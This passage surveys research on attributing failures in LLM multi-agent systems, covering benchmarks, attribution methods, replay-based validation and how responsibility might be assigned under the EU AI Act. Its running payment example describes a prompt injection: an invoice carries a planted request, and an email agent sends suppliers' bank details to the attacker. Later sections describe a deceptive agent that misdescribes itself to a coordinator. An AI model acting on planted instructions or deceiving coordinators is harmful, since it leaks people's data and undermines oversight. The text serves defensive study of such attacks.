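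Most researchers use a counterfactual rule. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success, and the earliest decisive step is the one to find. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. If τᵢ is the run that would have followed had the agent acted correctly at step i, the target is

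i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

Suppose the payment task fails without an attack. (If someone had planted an instruction, finding the faulty step would not identify who planted it.) In step 1, the search agent converts a scanned invoice to text and misreads one digit of the account number. In step 2, the spreadsheet agent copies the number into the sheet. In step 3, the same agent compares the sheet with the supplier register but fails to mark the mismatch. In step 4, the email agent sends the sheet to the payments desk, which would have held back a marked row but instead pays the wrong account.

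Correcting step 1 would have put the right number in the sheet, and correcting step 3 would have stopped the payment. Both steps are decisive, so i* = min {1, 3} = 1, and the search agent is responsible.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. The decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake, the run is recoverable until that component misses it. Under this rule, the decisive step is 3, and the spreadsheet agent is responsible.

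Each answer suggests a different repair. Fixing the comparison in step 3 would catch wrong account numbers from any source, while better scanning would prevent only this kind of error. But if every failure is attributed to the last check, nobody learns that the search agent misreads scans.

TraceElephant's rule is also hard to apply. In its formal version, failure is inevitable only if every feasible continuation fails. But a language model can do many unexpected things, and the email agent might happen to notice the wrong number. Applied literally, the rule would therefore move the decisive step towards the end of many runs. Chen and colleagues' annotators avoid this by asking whose job it was to catch the mistake. That works for step 3, whose purpose is clear, but less well for a critic with a vague instruction to review the results.

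Studies usually report separate scores for how often a method identifies the right agent and how often it identifies the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent score is coarser, because a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step. In the payment run, a developer who knows only that the spreadsheet agent was at fault still has to work out whether the copying or the comparison caused the failure.

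### What the first benchmark's logs left out

Who&When, published in May 2025, established the earliest-decisive-step rule as the usual target. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems, with labels that several annotators agreed on after discussion. Of these logs, 58 come from Magentic-One and the other 126 from teams assembled automatically by a program called Captain-Agent, so the systems are less varied than they might appear. The best results in the original study were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

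Some of the difficulty came from the prompts. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines. These two changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 24%.

The logs also record what each agent produced but not everything it received. In the payment run, such a log would show the wrong number in the sheet but not whether the spreadsheet agent had received that number. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

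TraceElephant, published in April 2026, adds the missing inputs, each agent's configuration and the system's design. Its 220 failures come from Magentic-One, Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent, a single-agent system for software repair. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it could open individual steps as needed and had the correct answer to the task.

| Available evidence | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
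|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy in identifying the step that caused a failure by up to 76%. This is a relative increase. Accuracy rose 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%, so the method still chose the wrong step about seven times in ten. Re-running the system added three points, or about seven more correct answers among the 220 failures.

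Without the correct answer to the task, accuracy with the full trace fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Someone investigating a wrong payment usually has the correct answer, because the supplier register contains the right account number.

Who&When and TraceElephant use different rules and different runs, so the improvement over Who&When's 14.2% doesn't cleanly measure progress. The comparison within TraceElephant is better evidence that the inputs matter. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once and saw only the outputs, it scored 51% on TraceElephant for identifying the agent and 16% for identifying the step, close to its scores on Who&When. Recording what each agent saw therefore has a measurable benefit.

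Planning errors are particularly hard to find. For Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52% when the decisive step was in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first third. Most of its decisive steps come early, when the orchestrator plans the task and assigns the work. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may show no symptoms until a later step fails. For example, a plan that omits the register check looks harmless until the agent makes the wrong payment.

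### Reading the log or searching it

The simplest method, called All-at-Once, is to give a model the whole log and ask it which agent and step caused the failure. The model can see how later events relate to earlier ones, but the important details may be scattered through a long log.

Step-by-Step shows the model one step at a time and stops when the model identifies a mistake. This keeps each decision small, but the model has to judge each step without the later steps that show its consequences. For example, a misread digit in step 1 of the payment run looks like any other digit until something contradicts it.

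In Binary Search, the model repeatedly judges which half of the remaining log contains the mistake. For the payment run, it might first choose between steps 1–3 and steps 4–5. If it chooses steps 4–5 because the wrong payment became visible there, it cannot return to the misread invoice.

Luo, Ling and Fang (November 2026) re-ran ten existing methods with the same models in *CoLFA* and compared them with their own method, also called CoLFA. The step accuracies below are for GLM-5.3-Flash. LongRCA is a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The model had the tasks' correct answers on Who&When but not on LongRCA.

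| Method | How it examines the log | Who&When | LongRCA | Tokens per Who&When log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | Reads everything in one pass | 9.8% | 1.1% | 8,200 |
| A2P | Reads everything, with guidance on reasoning about causes | 40.8% | 16.5% | 8,400 |
| Step-by-Step | Examines one step at a time | 30.4% | 8.3% | 32,000 |
| Binary Search | Halves the log repeatedly | 28.3% | 3.5% | 15,300 |
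| RAFFLES | Proposes suspicious steps and checks them | 41.3% | 21.8% | 34,200 |
| CHIEF | Builds a graph of causes | 31.5% | Not tested | 69,300 |
| CoLFA | Follows links back from the result | 46.7% | 23.6% | 7,100 |

A2P was about four times as accurate as All-at-Once on Who&When while using almost the same number of tokens, so the instructions can matter more than the amount of analysis. Long runs are still a serious problem for every method in the table, and even the best one found the exact step in fewer than a quarter of the LongRCA failures.

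Using a stronger model considerably improves the results of the plain All-at-Once prompt, which reached 28.3% on Who&When with Claude Sonnet 5.5. CoLFA scored 46.2% with the same model, no better than with the cheaper GLM model.

### Training a model on known failures

A developer can also train a model specifically for attribution. This requires many labelled failures, and labelling them by hand is slow. According to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), its annotators typically took 30 to 40 minutes per run.

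Researchers therefore generate failures whose cause they already know. *AgenTracer* describes doing this by changing a step in a failed run and replaying it, or by inserting an error into a run. AgenTracer-8B, a small model trained on such data, outperformed much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a newer trained method that also predicts the type of error.

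*Who&When Pro* applies the second idea on a large scale. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error, and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the error made it fail. The labels for the resulting 12,326 failures come from the inserted errors rather than from someone's reading of a log.

Inserted errors seem much easier to attribute than natural ones. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran All-at-Once with the same three models on both benchmarks. Its step accuracy was 15% to 18% on Who&When and 68% to 72% on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. Inserted errors may stand out more, and their labels are less open to dispute. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on real failures.

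*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly saturated. Runs with several agents are harder to attribute and closer to a plan-and-execute system with sub-agents.

### How EMFA traces an error

Other methods first identify which steps used which information. Liao and colleagues published one such method, EMFA (Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution), in October 2026. It has five stages, and the payment run illustrates how they fit together.

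1. **Find where the failure became visible.** EMFA derives the requirements for success from the user's request. It then searches the last five steps backwards for the one that delivered the result. Here that is step 4, in which the email agent sent the sheet.
2. **Draw the dependencies.** A model groups the steps into subtasks and links each step to the steps that used its output. The text from step 1 went into step 2, the sheet from step 2 went into step 3, and the checked sheet went into step 4. Fixed rules add obvious links that the model missed, such as one between an instruction and the reply to it.
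3. **Trace the error.** EMFA follows the links back from step 4 to collect the relevant steps. It then goes through them in order and labels what happened to the error. The search agent introduced it in step 1, the spreadsheet agent carried it forward in steps 2 and 3, and it reached the payments desk in step 4. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat the same action without making progress.
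4. **Choose candidates.** EMFA keeps at most two candidates from the error path and two from any loops. In the payment run these could be steps 1 and 3, with none from loops.
5. **Compare the corrections.** A model judges whether a minimal repair of each candidate would have prevented the failure. Here both would, so EMFA applies rules that favour the step that introduced the error. It should return step 1 and the search agent.

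The first stage is weak in a case like this because the clerk's request does not include the suppliers' account numbers. To establish that the payment went to the wrong account, EMFA would have to detect the conflict between the sheet and the register elsewhere in the trace.

The loops matter in other runs. If the search agent tried ten times to open an unreadable scan, no false information would pass between steps, so following dependencies would not reveal the problem.

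With GPT-4o and without the tasks' correct answers, EMFA achieved these results on Who&When:

| Logs | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy | Step accuracy of random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (58) | 74.14% | 32.76% | 4.20% |
| Captain-Agent (126) | 66.67% | 50.00% | 19.10% |

Random choice finds the step that caused the failure much more often in the Captain-Agent logs because they are short, averaging 8.7 steps. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, All-at-Once, Step-by-Step and Binary Search all did worse than random choice at finding that step in those logs.

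EMFA had the highest step accuracy in the comparison on both sets, but its lead over CHIEF on the 58 Magentic-One logs was only two logs. EMFA found the correct step in 19 (32.76%) and CHIEF in 17 (29.31%).

The evidence that tracing errors helps is stronger. When Liao and colleagues let a model choose the candidates directly and kept the final stage unchanged, step accuracy fell to 18.97% on the Magentic-One logs and 29.35% on the others. Removing the search for loops had little effect on the Magentic-One logs but reduced accuracy on the others from 50.00% to 33.33%.

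EMFA did worse with the three newer models tested than with GPT-4o. On the Captain-Agent logs, its step accuracy with the newer models was between 39.68% and 40.48%. EMFA's prompts and rules may suit GPT-4o particularly well, so switching to a newer model may not improve its accuracy.

### Later results on the same logs

DeFA, which Deng and colleagues also published in October 2026, uses a similar graph but divides long runs into segments. When the model analyses one segment in detail, it also receives summaries of the others.

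In one Who&When log, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent used the table to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. The system answered five at step 19, but the correct answer was six. The table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the second agent overlooked it. DeFA therefore attributed the failure to step 16, which matched the annotators' label.

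Across all 184 logs, DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of cases and the agent in 68.5% to 72.3%, depending on the model. Its step accuracy was 7.6 to 9.8 points higher than the best competing method's with the same model. EMFA's two results correspond to a step accuracy of about 44.6% on all the logs, and CoLFA's was 44.6% to 46.7%. The best methods now find about half of the decisive steps in these logs. The three methods can't be ranked from these figures because the studies used different models, and Luo and colleagues gave CoLFA the tasks' correct answers while Liao and colleagues withheld them from EMFA.

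CoLFA uses ordinary code instead of asking a model to build a graph. The code starts from the final result and follows handovers between agents, as well as numbers, identifiers and phrases that appear in more than one step. The model then reads the selected steps and an overview of the run in a single call. This is a sensible approach for a wrong account number, because the number connects the sheet to the search agent's text. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the recorded links. If they don't lead to the decisive step, the model cannot choose it.

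Published scores also depend heavily on the setup. Liao and colleagues list CHIEF's step accuracy as 29.31% on the Magentic-One logs and 45.60% on the Captain-Agent logs. When Luo and colleagues re-ran CHIEF with two newer models, its accuracy was 10.3% to 13.8% on the first set and 36.5% to 41.3% on the second. Comparisons under one setup are therefore a better guide for developers choosing a method than the best figure reported for each.

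### Predicting the effect of a correction, or testing it

EMFA's last stage asks a model what would have happened if the step had been corrected. The result is still an inference from the log, because EMFA does not correct the step and run the system again. Liao and colleagues clearly say that they do not rerun the system, and compare their approach to the way human annotators labelled Who&When.

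Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about why an agent failed should rest on a re-run, or on a method validated against re-runs. In a re-run, researchers restore the system to its state at the suspected step, change only the part of the history under suspicion, and let the same agent continue. Without this, they argue, researchers cannot use a label to tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

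Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, comes closer to this standard. It divides a failed run into trials, each of which starts when the planner writes or revises the plan. For each trial, a model hypothesizes which step was faulty and proposes a correction to the plan or to an instruction. DoVer then replays the trial from that point three times. The hypothesis counts as validated if at least two replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents usually carry out the correction but make little or no progress.

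The three sets of tasks that Ma and colleagues used for this test, all run on Magentic-One, included 234 such trials. Adding up their results gives:

| Result of the test | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partly validated (progress without success) | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

The tests refuted almost as many hypotheses as they validated. GPT-4o proposed the hypotheses, and a newer model might do better, but plausible explanations drawn from a log still need to be checked.

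Most inconclusive results arose because the agents did not carry out the correction. In one case, DoVer told the web agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only once. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and better PDF handling, DoVer solved three of the previously inconclusive cases.

A successful replay can also be luck. If a run would succeed 30% of the time without the correction, at least two of three replays would succeed about 22% of the time even if the correction did nothing. Replaying the run without the correction shows how often it succeeds by chance.

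TraceElephant's re-runs test less than DoVer's. TraceElephant corrects a step and checks only the next three, because later randomness makes the result harder to interpret. This can show that the agent behaves better for a while, but not that the task would have succeeded. Three steps are enough to see the corrected sheet go out in the five-step payment run, but in a 100-step run they may end well before the result.

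Re-running the payment task also requires a test copy of the mail server and the payments desk, or the test could send money. The correction must cover everything the mistake changed. If a developer corrects the search agent's text after the spreadsheet agent has filled in its sheet, the history is right but the sheet still contains the wrong number. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend either starting the test before the error or correcting the history and the state together.

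Restoring a system exactly requires more than its saved files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Restoring this position removed the differences.

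The final result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment shows that agreement between restored copies is not enough, and that at least one copy must be compared with the original run. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the replay methods they examined reports such a measurement. The experiment does not show how much differences from the original run affect agents that run on language models.

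A company that uses a model over the internet may be unable to replay a run exactly, because the provider's model can give different answers to the same input. The company can still run both versions many times and compare their success rates.

### Does a failure have one cause?

The formula for i* assumes that correcting a single step would make the run succeed. Suppose the search agent overlooks one invoice in step 1, and the email agent sends the sheet to the wrong desk in step 4. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave the clerk's task unfinished, so no step satisfies the rule and the run has no decisive error.

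The opposite problem is common when a system replans, because correcting any one of several mistakes might be enough to prevent the failure. Ma and colleagues describe a Magentic-One run with four trials. In the first, the agents tried to reach a web page by scrolling, and in the second they used a calendar. Each approach failed at a different point, and correcting either might have led to success. Choosing the earliest mistake is only a convention, and the later one may be just as worth fixing.

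Agents can also share responsibility for a failure within a trial. In the same run, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that did not exist. The web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When logs and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. Nine of these 14 runs contained several trials, five involved poor coordination, and in seven the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step, with some runs having more than one problem. GPT-5's step accuracy was 53% on the 15 clear cases and 7% on the uncertain ones. The groups are small, but unclear labels evidently explain only part of the low scores on Who&When, since GPT-5 also missed almost half of the clear cases.

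*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that a failure has a single cause. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good approach. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

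These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement over where a failure began. An expert who marks six steps and one who marks two will disagree about at least four, even if both consider the same step the most important. When annotators have to choose one step, they agree more often. On TraceElephant, their agreement before discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that, on a set of software tasks, pairs of annotators chose the same critical step in 66.7% of cases.

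Even so, when two experts disagree about a third of the cases, their labels are not a precise standard for judging a program. The benchmarks also leave out some of the hardest failures. *TRAJDEBUG* keeps a label only when at least two of three annotators agreed, and LongRCA excludes runs whose cause remained unclear. An investigator tracing a missing payment can't discard the case just because the evidence is ambiguous.

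In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked them and compared that ranking with one derived from several of a model's answers. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, and a random ranking scored 0.13. This shows real ability, but the score gives partial credit, so it cannot be compared with accuracy at finding one exact step.

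*DCFA* (2026) answers the objection on practical grounds, defending the decisive error as the most useful point for repairing a failure. Developers do need a place to start, and the ranking by In and colleagues also gives them one by putting first the steps that all experts marked. It is still disputed whether a tool should report only one step. A short ranked list seems better for debugging, because the developer can test the first correction and move on to the next if it fails.

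Some evidence suggests that diagnoses help with repairs. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's explanations to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. Luo and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether CoLFA's answers lead to effective repairs.

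Exact accuracy can also understate how useful an answer is. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each make the same failed run succeed. In the payment run, a tool that chose the register check in step 3 would be marked wrong under the earliest-step rule, but its answer would still lead the developer to a repair that stops the wrong payment.

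## From the faulty step to the responsible party

A developer who finds the faulty step can repair the system, but someone must still be held responsible for the harm. A trace lists agents, which can't pay compensation, and it may not include the people and companies behind them. An attacked run may not contain a faulty step at all.

Suppose the attacker's invoice includes a request for a copy of the payment sheet, supposedly for an audit. The search agent reports this request along with the amount due, because its job is to report what the invoices contain. The orchestrator passes the request on, and the email agent sends the sheet, which contains every supplier's bank details, to the attacker as well as to the payments desk. The suppliers are still paid on time.

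The search for a decisive error finds nothing here, because it starts from a failed run and this run did what the clerk asked. If developers counted any leak as a failure, the decisive error would be the search agent's report, the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the leak. But the search agent, like the other two agents, had followed its instructions. Changing the report might be a good repair, but that doesn't mean anyone did something wrong.

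### The candidates

At least six parties contributed to the leak, and each would face a different question:

| Party | Contribution | Question about its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the planted text | Wrote the request into the invoice | Did the author intend the leak? |
| Supplier of the document store | Delivered the invoice to the agent | Had it promised to screen documents? |
| Developer who joined the agents | Let text from an invoice reach the email agent as a request | Did the developer ignore a known kind of attack? |
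| Company that deployed the system | Let the email agent write to any address | Why did it grant more access than the step needed? |
| Clerk | Started the run and perhaps approved the email | Did the screen show the outside recipient? |
| Model provider | Supplied a model that followed the planted text | Had it described the model's weaknesses honestly? |

One party can have several roles. A company that builds its own payment system is both developer and deployer. The attacker deserves most of the blame, but victims may never identify the attacker or recover any money, so in practice the dispute is often among the other five.

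Investigators can answer only some of these questions from a trace. It can show that the email agent had permission to write to any address, but the reason it had that permission may be in a contract, a design document or someone's memory.

### Tracing the action to the planted text

Investigators first need to know which text caused the action. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding it. (This is unrelated to AgenTracer, the model trained to attribute failures.) The method starts from a suspicious action someone has already noticed, such as the email to the attacker, and works back to the user request that preceded it. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to connect each tool call with the information that prompted it.

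The method then compares each call with what the request allows. A call departs from the request if the agent performs an unauthorised operation, chooses the wrong target or breaks a condition such as a spending limit. The method traces these calls back, and if they lead to outside content, it reports that content as the source of an injection.

Yao and colleagues tested the tracing method on 600 logs of successful attacks, hidden among records of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94.2% of cases, it identified the exact log entry through which the planted text arrived. On a separate set of 100 attacks it reached 94%, while five earlier tracing methods scored between 40% and 76%. Two general-purpose agents that read the logs directly scored 69% and 70%.

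Accuracy fell from 91% to 64% on another 100 attacks when a model had no structured list of permitted operations and simply judged whether each call fitted the user's request. The method also needs the agent's reasoning records, which some model providers don't supply.

False facts could be harder to trace than planted commands. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the method allows the payee and the amount to come from that file. The clerk's request to pay this week's invoices could similarly allow the account number to come from an invoice. A payment to the attacker's account might then look permitted, and the method would report no injection.

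*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the difficulty of tracing an action to its source depends on the question. Its benchmark pairs each action with an auditor's question, such as which policy justified the action or where one of its values came from. Its method uses small models to rank earlier parts of the log by relevance to the question, and needs no access to the model that acted. For unsafe actions, the method found the source in 94.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 98.8%. For questions about where a particular value came from, the figures were 36.5% and 67.7%.

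The unsafe actions came from AgentDojo, whose planted instructions are often conspicuous. A value such as an account number may appear many times in a log, and in 73.3% of the method's errors on such questions, it chose a later mention instead of the first. In the payment task, that would mean attributing a number from the invoice to the payment sheet.

### What happens when several agents are involved

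Neither study reports tracing planted text through a run with several agents. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Tang and colleagues introduced in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), comes closer. It looks for three kinds of influence: outside content that reappears in an action, perhaps reworded; content that changes which action the agent chooses; and content that returns later from memory or through another agent. For the second kind, it tests whether the agent would have taken the same action without the suspected text.

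NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows from untrusted text to sensitive actions in 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote for 20 agent frameworks, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Only 30 of the scenarios involved a flow from one session or agent to another, and NeuroTaint missed two of those.

Detecting an influence is easier than finding where it entered. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, NeuroTaint detected 98% of the attacks but found the entry point in only 40%. They had to rebuild some competing methods from published descriptions, which may explain part of the gap between NeuroTaint and those methods.

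The best evidence from real multi-agent runs is about identifying the responsible agent rather than the responsible text. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents 975 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether one participant misuses its normal access. In one example, a service misdescribes itself so that a coordinator will choose it to report whether a payment has been approved. A model then had to name the culprit from the logs of one of three communication protocols. Its score, which falls when it accuses the wrong agent or misses the right one, averaged 29.7% with the protocols' own logs and 95.5% when the record also connected which agent was chosen, what it delivered, who used the result and what changed.

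The improvement varied by protocol:

| Protocol | Its own logs | With connected records |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |

ANP's logs recorded identities and successful calls but not which agent later used the result, so investigators could not tell from them who influenced the outcome.

These scores come from a simpler task than a real investigation, because the researchers had chosen the guilty participant in advance and excluded collusion. In the payment task, the same kind of record might correctly show that the search agent was the first to pass on the request, even though that agent was honest and the attacker was outside the system.

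Attackers can also exploit the distance between cause and symptom. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure that appears in agent C but began with a compromise of agent A. An investigator who traces the failure back from C without records linking the agents will probably blame agent B, which only acted on what A had decided.

There is little evidence so far on tracing a harmful action back through several agents to the exact planted text. *AttnTrace* (2025) traces malicious actions to planted text in an agent's memory, which is only part of that task. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the user's request or outside text is driving a proposed tool call before the call is made. This could prevent harm, but investigators still need a way to trace the attacks that get through.

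### A proposal to calculate responsibility

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a sufficiently detailed record would make responsibility computable. It begins with an agent built from skills that each passed a safety review but together break a regulation, a problem that no review of a single skill could have found.

They give no data for this case, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose one skill in the payment system reads suppliers' bank details but sends nothing, while another emails reports but has no access to confidential data. A reviewer could reasonably approve each skill on its own, but an agent with both can email the bank details to an outsider.

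The proposal first measures each party's causal contribution. For a party p, a harm ω and a run τ,

κ(p) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. If the leak was certain with both skills and impossible without either, κ is 1 for each skill's author.

A contribution counts only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The test is what an informed person in that role should have known, so a company can't escape by failing to document its system. If f(p) is 1 for foreseeable harm and 0 otherwise, the party's share of responsibility is

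ρ(p) ∝ κ(p) × f(p)

The individual shares and a remainder must add up to 1. The remainder goes to the institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation.

In the example, the skill authors may have had no way to know that anyone would combine their work. If so, their shares are zero. The developer who combined the skills could have foreseen the leak and receives a share. This result seems sensible, but it depends on a judgement about foreseeability that can't be derived from the log.

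The formula also doesn't determine the size of the developer's share. Proportionality fixes only the ratios between individual shares, and the institutional share makes up the rest of the total. The conditions therefore allow a split of 100% for the developer and nothing for institutions, or 10% for the developer and 90% for institutions.

Hu and colleagues then divide responsibility further, into dimensions such as law, standards and professional practice, and give each dimension a weight. They accept that people have to choose the weights, but argue that writing them down reveals disagreements about values that an informal verdict can hide. That is a good reason to document the weights, but they are still judgements rather than measurements.

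Their experiments test only whether trained monitors can predict, from the beginning of a run, that the task is about to fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks, but the experiments did not measure how harm changes when a party's decisions are removed, which κ requires. The payment run that leaked bank details would count as a success in this kind of test because it completed its task.

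The inference from a warning sign to the responsible party is also weak. In a web-browsing example, one warning sign is a badly chosen search query, which the monitor associates with a 51% risk of failure. Hu and colleagues attribute the query to a skill developer who failed to specify what the agent should search, but the model, the user's wording or the website could equally explain it.

### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

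Calculating κ requires deciding what each party should have done instead. Suppose the leak needed the attacker's invoice, the clerk's request and the company's broad permissions. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak, so κ is 1 for all three parties. If they could all have foreseen fraud by email, the formula gives the clerk and the attacker equal shares.

One could avoid this by replacing the clerk's decision with what a careful clerk would have done. A careful clerk would also have asked the system to pay the invoices, so κ falls to zero. But this works only because someone has already decided that the clerk behaved properly, and κ then restates that moral judgement as a number.

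Relying on κ can also miss people who clearly failed in a duty. Suppose the developer leaves out the check against the supplier register, and the payments desk never looks at the marks the check would have added. Correcting either failure alone would not stop a wrong payment, so κ is zero for both. For the same reason, some failed runs have no decisive error.

Intention is also missing, since an attacker who plants a false account number and an honest supplier who mistypes one can have the same causal effect. Another difficulty is that the deceiver's κ would depend heavily on how careful the other agents were, even if the deception was the same. In the results for Agent-Canary-Mas, one class of attack on ANP got deceptive content past the first agent in 89% to 97% of completed runs, but changed the outcome in only 7% to 19% of those successes, apparently because later agents often checked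 the content or refused to rely on it.

Legal responsibility differs from causal contribution in further ways. A court may ask whether a party owed a duty to the victim and breached it. In many countries, it can hold one of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss and leave that party to recover money from the others. A contract can also move the cost to a party that did nothing wrong.

Many of these decisions still require causal evidence, and a good record can exonerate people. If the log shows that the clerk's screen hid the outside recipient, it is hard to blame her for approving the email. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. An investigator needs to establish the influence from the trace, then ask separately whether anyone was entitled to rely on the result. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues likewise say that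 their method does not assign responsibility to individuals and should support human judgement.

The most practical part of the proposal is that, before deployment, each party should document its obligations and the points at which it can intervene, and developers should test combinations of components. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 20 skills that can all run together have more than a million combinations of two or more. Testing the pairs that connect confidential data to an outside channel would be a more realistic start.

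### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides most duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A company that builds a payment system for its own use can be both a provider and a deployer.

The Act's main rules on records and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered by Annex III. Paying supplier invoices doesn't obviously fit Annex III, so these rules probably wouldn't cover the payment agent, even if it controlled large sums. They would be much more likely to cover an agent that ranked job applicants.

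For high-risk systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires:

- **Records.** Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Human oversight.** Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider has to design for this, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

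These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

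According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They include giving technical information to developers who build on the model. This information helps developers learn about the model's weaknesses, but the duty to share it doesn't make the provider responsible for every agent built with the model.

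### Where the chain of duties breaks

Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Outside suppliers of tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are generally exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

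This fits a company that buys a document reader and integrates it over several months better than it fits an agent that finds another agent during a run and sends it work seconds later. The Act was not written around orchestrators, sub-agents or delegation chains, and it doesn't specify which company must preserve the link between an instruction and the action another company's agent takes. Article 12 requires logs but does not explicitly require them to record plan versions or the origin of each piece of text. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be shorter than the time an agent keeps its notes.

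Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and access in advance, decide which actions a person must approve, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and prepare users for their role. In the payment task, the first two measures could have prevented the leak by restricting the email agent's recipients and requiring approval for any new outside address. The framework makes people and organisations accountable for their agents, but it is voluntary and does not specify who pays for a loss.

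The AI Act doesn't decide that either. Hu and colleagues refer to the presumption of fault in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only natural persons, so a supplier that is a company could not use it to claim for leaked bank details. The supplier would have to rely on its contract or on national law, and would still need evidence of how the payment sheet reached the attacker.
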